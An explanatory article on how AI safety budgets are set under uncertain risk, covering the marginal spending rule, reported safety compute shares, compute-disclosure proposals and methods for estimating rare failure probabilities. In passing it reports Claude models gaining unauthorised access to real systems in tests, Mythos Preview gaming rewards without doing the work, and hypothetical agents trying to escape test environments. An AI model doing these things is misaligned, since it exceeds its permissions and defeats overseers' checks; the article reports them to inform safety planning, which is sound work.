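# How Safety Research Budgets Are Set When Risk Is Uncertain and Changing

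## The budget decision and its basic terms

A safety budget is the money, staff time and equipment that an organisation commits to making a dangerous system less likely to cause harm, or to limiting the harm it does cause. Operators of dams, power networks and nuclear plants have set such budgets for decades, and their regulators have written methods for setting them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same decision with much less evidence. A dam's owner can look up how often similar dams have failed, but there is no comparable record for a newly trained AI model.

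### What the money buys

A safety budget pays for research into new safeguards, testing, and running existing safeguards. At an AI company, running safeguards includes operating the filters that block dangerous requests and paying people to review suspicious conversations. This spending is the easiest of the three to value because the company can count the requests its filters blocked, estimate how many would have led to harm, and compare the harm prevented with what the filters cost.

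Testing is harder to value because a test does not reduce risk by itself. An inspection that finds a crack in a dam makes nobody safer until someone repairs the crack or lowers the water level. The value of a test therefore depends on what the operator would have done without it, and a test that could not change any decision has no value.

Research is the hardest item to budget for, because the organisation pays before anyone knows the result, which may be nothing or a method that protects every later system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI development should go, lists three main kinds of AI safety research: alignment, which tries to give models the aims their makers want them to have; interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings; and testing. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of this work provides.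 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has argued that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with those of a few years ago. Gan treats this as grounds for optimism but not as a number a regulator could use. Gan also assumes that knowledge gained now will keep protecting later, stronger models. If a method stops working on the next model, the research that produced it was worth much less than it seemed.

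AI developers must also budget computing power, their main input, alongside money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes models more able. While a chip runs a safety experiment, it earns nothing from customers and does not advance the next model. The uses can overlap, though, because legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. Public commitments tend to specify the resources for safety research but not the intended result. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured on aligning superintelligent AI, but gave no figure for how much risk the work would remove.

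### Probability, loss and what remains

The *failure probability* is the chance that a system causes a stated harm over a stated period or number of uses. An estimate needs to specify both the harm and the period or number of uses. For example, a constant 2% chance per year adds up to about an 18% chance over ten years. If two people both say "2%", but one means per year and the other means over ten years, they may not notice that their estimates differ by a factor of about nine.

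The *expected loss* is the probability of failure multiplied by the size of the loss. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, uses this product to measure risk in gas and electricity networks. Its *NARM Handbook* (2025) defines the risk of an asset as its probability of failure times the monetary value of the consequences, which are interrupted supply, injury and death, environmental damage, and the company's own costs. According to the handbook, the calculation is rarely a single multiplication. Engineers usually have to combine figures for different components, ways of failing and kinds of harm, and use standard government values for harms that have no market price.

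Expected loss is an average, and for rare disasters it doesn't match the loss in any actual year. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion in a year has an expected loss of $200 million, but the actual loss will be either zero or $10 billion. An organisation that could not survive a $10 billion loss has reason to consider more than the average.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the organisation has put a safety measure in place. *Marginal risk reduction* is the fall in expected loss from the next unit of spending. In most models of safety spending, this reduction shrinks as the budget grows, which economists call *diminishing returns*. A sensible manager funds the cheap and effective measures first, then the less cost-effective ones.

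*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that pay for safety training data with diminishing returns. The cost of accidents above an unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to 1/*n*^β, where *n* is the number of safety training examples and β reflects how easily the model learns from them. If β were one half, going from 1,000 examples to 4,000 would halve that cost, and halving it again would take 16,000. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. It therefore gives no grounds for assuming that research on preventing catastrophes would reduce risk as smoothly. Such research might yield little for years until one idea succeeds.

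### The marginal rule

The basic rule for a safety budget is to keep spending while each additional dollar reduces expected loss by more than a dollar, and to stop when the reduction falls to exactly one dollar. Spending beyond that point would cost the organisation more than it saves.

Let *z* be spending, *L* the loss, and *p*(*z*) the failure probability after spending *z*. The organisation wants to minimise spending plus remaining expected loss, *z* + *p*(*z*)·*L*. With diminishing returns, this total is lowest where the last dollar spent removes exactly one dollar of expected loss, or −*p*′(*z*)·*L* = 1. If even the first dollar removes less than a dollar of expected loss, the best budget is zero.

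Gordon and Loeb published the best-known formal model of this decision in 2002, for computer security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns the model into a rule for managers: a firm should invest another $1 million in protecting a database if that would reduce its expected loss by more than $1 million. Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad classes of assumption about how spending reduces risk, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Later mathematicians extended this result to many more cases, but Willemson and Hausken found cases where it does not hold. The 37% limit is useful for checking a proposed budget but should not be used as a target.

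A higher failure probability does not always justify a larger budget. In the paper's example, a 60% chance of a breach justifies spending $4 million to protect a $100 million database. At an 80% chance, the same assumptions justify only $3 million. The example assumes that spending reduces risk faster in the most vulnerable systems, so after the first $3 million, too little risk remains to justify spending a fourth million.

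### An invented developer with three budgets

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI developer faces a 2% chance of an accident in the coming year that would cost $10 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. The safety team offers three packages. The $20 million package would leave 60% of the risk in place, the $60 million package would leave 35%, and the $150 million package would leave 25%.

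With no spending, the total of spending and remaining expected loss is $200 million. The small package costs $20 million and leaves $120 million of expected loss, for a total of $140 million. The large package costs $150 million and leaves $50 million, for a total of $200 million, the same as spending nothing. The middle package costs $60 million and leaves $70 million, for a total of $130 million, the lowest of the four.

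The steps between packages show why. The first $20 million removes $80 million of expected loss, or $4 for each dollar. The next $40 million removes $50 million, or $1.25 for each dollar. The last $90 million removes only $20 million, about 22 cents for each dollar, so the developer should stop before it. (The large package does make the system safer than the middle one. It just costs more than the extra safety is worth on these figures.)

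The next table repeats the sum for failure probabilities ten times lower and ten times higher.

| Budget ($ million) | Share of risk left | Total at 0.2% ($ million) | Total at 2% ($ million) | Total at 20% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | **20** | 200 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 60% | 32 | 140 | 1,220 |
| 60 | 35% | 67 | **130** | 760 |
| 150 | 25% | 155 | 200 | **650** |

The developer does best by spending nothing at 0.2% and by buying the largest package at 20%. The best choice changes at 0.5%, 1.6% and 9%. An estimate of 2% is close to the 1.6% boundary, so a modest downward correction would make the small package the better choice.

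The rule sets the safety budget at zero whenever the stakes are low enough. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar result for a firm that deploys AI and has to defend it against attackers. If the system's capability multiplied by the scale of a possible breach loss, both in the model's own units, is one or less, the firm should spend nothing on dedicated defence. Above one, defence per unit of AI deployed should rise with the square root of that product, minus one, so more capable systems need more protection per unit even if the firm deploys no more of them.

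The best choice can also change with the share of risk each package leaves. If the middle package left 45% of the risk instead of 35%, its total at a 2% failure probability would rise to $150 million, and the small package would become the best choice. These percentages describe how well safety work performs, which nobody has measured for research.

The best budget also depends on whose losses count. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that includes the costs a breach imposes on outsiders as well as the firm's own. If the invented developer would bear only $2 billion of the $10 billion loss, its private expected loss would be $40 million. Spending nothing would then be its cheapest option, although the middle package would still be best for everyone taken together.

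### From maintaining equipment to retraining a model

Owners of long-lived equipment apply the same reasoning year after year through *asset management*, which means using records of condition, failure rates and costs to plan inspection, repair and replacement across a stock of equipment. They first list what they own, and inspectors assess the condition of each item. Britain's electricity distributors convert the results into a health index, which relates to the probability of failure, and a criticality index, which relates to the consequences (Energy Networks Association, *DNO CNAIM V3.0 Methodology Changes Explained*, 2026). Owners then forecast failures. For water companies, Reckon (2025) proposes basing these forecasts on an asset's age and condition and on past failures of similar assets. Planners compare interventions, such as refurbishing a transformer now or replacing it later, by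 their cost and the risk each would remove over the following years. The company or its regulator funds the chosen work, and Ofgem can adjust that funding afterwards if a network delivers more or less risk reduction than it promised. Finally, the owners review the method. The distributors' 2026 proposals would add models for batteries and pole-mounted transformers and change how the method forecasts ageing in different climates.

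An AI model can be listed on such a register, since ISO's *Asset management* (2024), the international standard on the subject, allows assets to be non-physical. But the model's failures are hard to forecast because the developer keeps changing the model.

The changes come from training runs. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers that together determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A *training run* is one period of computation that creates a model or changes an existing one. Computers repeatedly give the model examples or tasks, score its outputs, and adjust the numbers slightly to make better-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour directly. Because the same numbers serve many purposes, a run meant to improve a model's ability to write code can also alter how it responds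 to a dangerous request, or what it does when it meets an obstacle. Developers have to test for such side effects because they cannot infer them from the data and scoring they chose.

Gan accounts for this in the risk calculation by separating two sources of danger. One grows with each month that a model is in use. The other, which Gan calls step hazard, comes from training a stronger model "whose properties nobody yet knows", and it grows with the gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an assumption, without measuring how much real training runs change risk. If a new run raised the invented developer's failure probability from 2% to 10%, the best of the three packages would change from the $60 million one to the $150 million one, even if every safeguard worked as well on the new model as on the old.

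This arithmetic is hard to apply to a real budget for three reasons. First, the failure probability is hard to know. If a developer's experts put it anywhere between 0.2% and 20%, the right choice could be anything from spending nothing to buying the largest package. Second, the people who decide, such as a board, a finance director or a regulator, usually did not do the analysis, and they need to see how much risk each option leaves and how far to trust the figures. Third, the risk changes. A developer that settles on $60 million in January may be running a different model by June, with a failure probability that nobody has estimated yet.

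## What AI developers spend on safety and how it is counted

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the clearest figure so far for how much a frontier developer puts into safety. In the week of 13–20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the research carried out by AI agents, the share was about 12%. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. Both figures are *safety compute shares*, meaning the fraction of a stated pool of computing power that goes to safety work. The pool matters as much as the percentage, because 6% of a company's research computing is less than 6% of all its computing.

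### One week at Anthropic

The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. The count of safety work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

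Many projects serve both safety and capability, so the share a company reports as safety depends on how it classifies them. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose a company uses 100 chip-hours, with six going to pure safety work, ten to projects that help both equally, and the other 84 to capability. Under Anthropic's rule, the company would report 6% of its computing power as safety work, although 16 of the hours contributed to safety. Anthropic calls its figures conservative for this reason.

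Computing power is also an incomplete measure of effort. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less of it than training very large models does. If a company spent $1 billion on research computing and $200 million on researchers, and gave safety 6% of the computing and a quarter of the researchers, safety would receive $60 million plus $50 million, or about 9% of the combined budget. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track spending and researchers' time as part of a wider set of measures, which would show some of what a compute share misses.

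The 12% can't be added to the 6%. If the agents' research is part of the total that the 6% describes, the rest of the research must have a safety share below 6%. For example, if agents used a quarter of the research computing, the other three quarters would have a safety share of 4%.

One week is also a short sample. If a large training run ended and capability work halved, safety's share would rise from 6% to about 11% even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly and to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them, which should make it easier to distinguish a change in priorities from a change in the training schedule.

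Anthropic used 6 to 12% of its research computing, not of all its computing, for safety research and testing. It reported on the monitoring of its agents separately. Some press reports got the figure wrong. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gives both pools correctly.

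Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what the 6% costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use. If the July share of 6% applied to that last amount, safety computing would have cost about $360 million over six months, or 4% of the whole computing bill. The true figure could be quite different, since the July week fell after those six months and "internal use" may include work outside Anthropic's research total. The estimate also excludes salaries.

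According to the Indian Express, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, and it described the returns on safety investments as unclear. Outsiders can therefore guess at the cost but cannot apply the marginal rule.

### Older targets and their denominators

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6% because the two are shares of different pools. OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years, as Gan notes. That fixed amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grows. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. If OpenAI's stock grew tenfold after 2023, the pledged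 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work, less than a year after forming it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders can check little about a four-year pledge with no yearly schedule before it ends.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites this proposal alongside OpenAI's pledge, but a budget covers salaries as well as chips. "Ethical use" also covers more than the alignment, interpretability and evaluation work in Anthropic's count. A company with large safety teams could meet the one-third target while devoting less than a third of its computing power to safety.

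More recently, OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (Heath, 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*). Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. If a monitored job costs $100 to run, checking it costs about $20 more. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge. It measures the compute used to run a safeguard on the jobs OpenAI monitors, and doesn't show how much the company spends on safety research.

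| Percentage | What it pays for | What it is a share of | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Safety research and testing | Anthropic's AI research and development compute, one week in July 2026 | Company's own count |
| 12% | Safety research and testing | The part of that work carried out by AI agents | Company's own count |
| 20% | Aligning superintelligent AI | Compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, over four years | Pledge |
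| At least 33% | Safety and ethical use | AI research and development budgets | Proposal by Bengio and co-authors |
| About 20% | Monitoring | OpenAI's monitored inference compute in 2026, as an added cost | Company's own statement |

Governments and philanthropic foundations also pay for safety research, mainly through grants and staff. To compare their totals with Anthropic's 6%, a reader would need a price for Anthropic's chips and the total for the salaries that the percentage leaves out.

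### How companies decide the amount

A fixed share, such as OpenAI's 20%, is the simplest way to set a budget. It is easy to announce, and safety teams don't have to win every argument about chips. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would go further and set minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, according to Gan. But a fixed share does not adjust when a new training run changes the risk.

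Companies can budget staff as well as money. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large temporary reassignment of staff. In early April 2026, the company's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences because it judged that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

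Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. This ties the budget to a result, because a team that makes slow progress stays longer and costs more. Measuring safety spending as a share of compute can leave out much of this kind of work. If all 150 engineers had stayed for three months, they would have done about 38 years of engineering work, and almost none of it would have appeared in a count of research computing.

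Anthropic described the move at the end of August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The move had begun months earlier and was not a response to those incidents. After the incidents, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and for several weeks paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. During the pauses, engineers built software that watches for a model trying to break out of its test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person.

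A safety budget may not record the time lost when a developer pauses work for safety reasons. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month in spring 2026 while staff checked them, and the checks flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, after finding that the model had learned to collect rewards without doing the assigned work. Discarding the result was a safety decision, but it would add no hours to the safety total because the chips had been used for capability training. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

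Competition can push developers to spend less on safety. A legal minimum could counter that pressure, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not set one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires companies that sign it to decide who is responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The board or an equivalent body must receive the results. The commitment also asks boards to oversee whether the responsible people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but it gives no amount or percentage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but also sets no minimum for spending.

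The word "appropriate" leaves the decision with the company, although an auditor could still check who made it and on what evidence. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving this job to internal auditors who report directly to the board. They expect audits of a company's governance to be fairly cheap and to stay valid for a long time. Audits of models give more direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they require scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. A company that often retrains its models would have to pay for model audits repeatedly.

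### A scheme for logging and publishing compute use

Anthropic chose which week to measure and how to count, so a 6% figure from another developer might not be comparable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a common measurement procedure, with an outside auditor to check the results. They intend it mainly for slowing, or "pacing", AI development by limiting the computing power used for capability research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly all pacing proposals short of switching off the chips depend on such disclosures. The disclosures would also show how much computing power a company uses for safety.

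First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research, the log also records the job's owner, stores the code and datasets, and links to any jobs or agents that the job started. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the exchange is later used for training. It also stores a transcript unless the customer's agreement forbids it. Internal use of models and monitoring have similar entries, and each monitoring entry links to the work being monitored.

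The company then converts the hours into a single unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest using the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as the standard. If a newer chip did the work of three H100s, an hour on it would count as three H100-hours. The company also estimates how much capacity sat idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

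Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. This is the hardest step. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capability as capability work, even a project that mainly improves safety but also makes the model slightly better at coding. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which could give a higher safety share if applied to the same records.

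Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that it is better to misclassify safety work as capability work than the reverse. The first mistake makes a pacing rule somewhat more restrictive than it needs to be, while the second can keep the rule from slowing anything. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and hard to abuse, they note, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly because it leaves companies free to spend their remaining computing power on safety. For someone judging a safety budget, though, the cautious rule leaves out useful safety work whenever that work also makes the model more capable.

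In the blog version of their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) itemise a hypothetical company's disclosures before and after it moves computing power away from capability research. The figures below are illustrative.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
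| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work, including the customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20% of all computing power. Most of the freed capacity goes to customers. Non-capability research, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%.

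That rise looks larger as a share of research computing than as a share of all computing power. Before the shift, non-capability research uses 4% of all computing power and about 6% of research computing, which is close to Anthropic's July figure. Afterwards, it uses 11% of all computing power, less than triple the earlier share, and about 37% of research computing, a sixfold increase. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the smaller amount of capability research. A company could truthfully quote the larger increase to advertise its commitment to safety, so a disclosure needs to show the full breakdown and the total amount of computing power.

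Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, together with the method, the chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, picked at random with projects that use more computing power more likely to be chosen. Readers could then judge whether those projects were really non-capability work. The disclosure would at first be part of the framework that SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want it to move as soon as possible to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reporting.

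Larsen and Dean consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but claim that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. No company has tried the scheme, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail". If the 6% means six percentage points of all computing power, an audit could easily confirm that capability work had fallen from 66% to 20%, but it could not reliably confirm the 4% that the example company uses for non-capability research, because the error could be larger than 4%.

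## Estimating a failure probability from few or no failures

The hypothetical developer's best budget ranged from nothing to $150 million, depending on whether its failure probability was 0.2%, 2% or 20%. An operator whose equipment fails often can estimate that probability by counting failures. The developer is concerned with an accident that has never happened, so it has to estimate the probability from tests in which nothing went wrong, the failure rates of individual safeguards, near misses, and expert opinion.

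### Tests without a failure

A test record with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure probability. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability *p*, and a tester runs it *n* times. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, and the tester treats higher values as implausible. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

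Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. The 99% upper bound is about 4.6/*n*. Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in their clinical trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The bound also depends on testers noticing failures when they happen, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

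*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear utility that used this kind of test. The utility wanted to show that its emergency reactor shutdown software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. It planned to run 5,000 simulated emergencies, which everyone involved accepted as realistic. Showing this with 99% confidence requires 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. The target was modest because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system that used no software.

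A Bayesian version of the test starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing what the assessor believed about *p* beforehand. A convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* behave roughly like counts of earlier failures and successes. After *r* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). An assessor who considers every value of *p* equally likely sets both parameters to 1. After *n* clean trials, the probability that *p* lies below some target *p*₀ is then 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^(*n*+1). The reactor would therefore need 4,602 clean demands, one fewer than under the classical method.

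The Bayesian version also gives an average failure probability, which an expected-loss calculation needs. With the same prior, this average is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean trials. After 3,000 clean trials it is about 1 in 3,000, a third of the 95% bound. But the average depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who set *a* to 0.1 instead of 1 would get about 1 in 30,000 from the same tests.

If the system fails during the test, the engineers fix the fault and start again. Littlewood and Wright argue that repeating the same test is too lenient, because a system given enough attempts will eventually pass by luck. Their rule counts all the demands so far. With one failure, the reactor software needs 6,635 demands in total, so it must handle another 5,635 without failure if it failed on the 1,000th, or another 2,033 if it failed on the 4,602nd. The rule doesn't account for a repair that introduces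 a worse fault, which is a bigger concern when the repair is another training run.

Many systems need a failure probability far below 1 in 1,000. The target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show why testing cannot support such a claim. An assessor who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for *t* hours without failing should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Even those odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. If an assessor tests a system for a thousand hours and claims it will run for a million, the claim rests mostly on what they believed before the test.

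In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because testers find the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

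An AI developer can run many more trials than an aircraft maker, because a model is easy to copy, but still too few to confirm a very low accident rate. Suppose the invented developer's model carries out 100 million tasks a year. A 2% annual chance of the $10 billion accident is then about 1 in 5 billion per task. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 15 billion trials without an accident, or 150 years of ordinary use.

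### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers who cannot test a whole system enough times can test its parts and combine the results. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Nuclear plants and aviation use both (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025).

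The analyst estimates the probability that each part will fail. If an accident requires several failures together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap. This gives a probability for the accident and a list of the parts that contribute most to it, which is useful for deciding where to spend.

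The multiplication is only correct if the parts fail independently. Suppose an AI developer has several safeguards that each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. Their misses could be independent, or half of each safeguard's misses could have the same cause, such as a rare language that none of them handles. The next table compares the chance that a dangerous request gets past all of them in each case.

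| Number of safeguards | Independent failures | Half of misses from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 200 |

The third safeguard removes 99% of the remaining risk if failures are independent, but only about half of one percent with the shared cause. In the second case, the developer has paid for almost no reduction in risk. Testing each safeguard on its own would not distinguish the two cases, since every safeguard misses 1 in 100 in both.

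Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. Experiments found that this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that different teams make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could establish independence at the low failure rates that aircraft need.

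A tree also leaves out any failure that its builders didn't think of, and people can disagree enormously about the numbers they put into it. In the best-known disagreement, estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, reported that range in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and management the lower ones. If a loss would cost $10 billion, the expected loss per flight is $100 million by the engineers' figure and $100,000 by management's.

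For the Space Shuttle's main engines alone, NASA management claimed a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman based his estimate on the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the known problems that nobody had fixed.

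Solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on Challenger, had a longer flight record. Out of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. In all, the Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure.

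### Near misses

A near miss, or *precursor*, is an event that went part of the way towards an accident before something stopped it. Near misses happen more often than accidents, so an operator can count them. The operator then estimates the chance that each would have ended in an accident, and multiplies the number of near misses by that chance.

Suppose the invented developer's monitoring catches AI agents making 40 serious attempts a year to escape their test environment. If its engineers think 1 such attempt in 2,000 would lead to the $10 billion accident, the estimated failure probability is 2% a year. If they think 1 in 20,000 would, the estimate is 0.2%, and the best budget falls from $60 million to zero. The budget therefore depends heavily on the engineers' judgement, even though the 40 attempts are an actual count. The count can also mislead, because better monitoring catches more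 attempts, so the estimate may rise even as the system becomes safer.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials mistook near misses for evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets on earlier flights, but officials judged the erosion acceptable because those flights had returned safely. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin for unexpected loads on a part that is working as designed. Engineers had not designed these seals to erode. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out damage three times worse on the next one.

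The earlier flights would have been weak evidence of safety even without the erosion. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th mission. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the probability of loss per flight.

An operator can also lower its count of near misses by changing the definition. The US aviation regulator treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Feynman found that the Shuttle programme had come to treat cracks as a maintenance matter and to count only a blade that broke completely as a failure. No engine had ever failed by that definition. An AI developer could similarly reclassify attempts to get around a restriction as ordinary software bugs, so anyone who uses a count of incidents needs to know whether the definition has changed.

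### Expert judgement

Experts can estimate a probability even when there is no record to calculate it from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses such estimates to assess power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The paper argues that early AI risk models will have to rely heavily on expert estimates because many of the feared events have no precedent.

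Researchers use a fixed procedure to collect expert estimates so that the most forceful participant does not decide the result. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. The experts wrote down their reasons, met online to discuss their disagreements, and then each gave a second set of estimates alone. This kind of survey, with discussion or feedback between rounds, is called a *Delphi study*.

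An expert is *well calibrated* if the truth falls inside their 90% ranges about 90% of the time. Organisers can check this by including questions to which they already know the answers, but an expert who is well calibrated on those may not be on an event that has never happened. An expert who disagrees with everyone else may be right but has some reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues used a weaker check and measured whether each expert's ranges widened as the expert's best guess moved away from the group's average. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some were about as sure when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. More oddly, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value they had been told to build on, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

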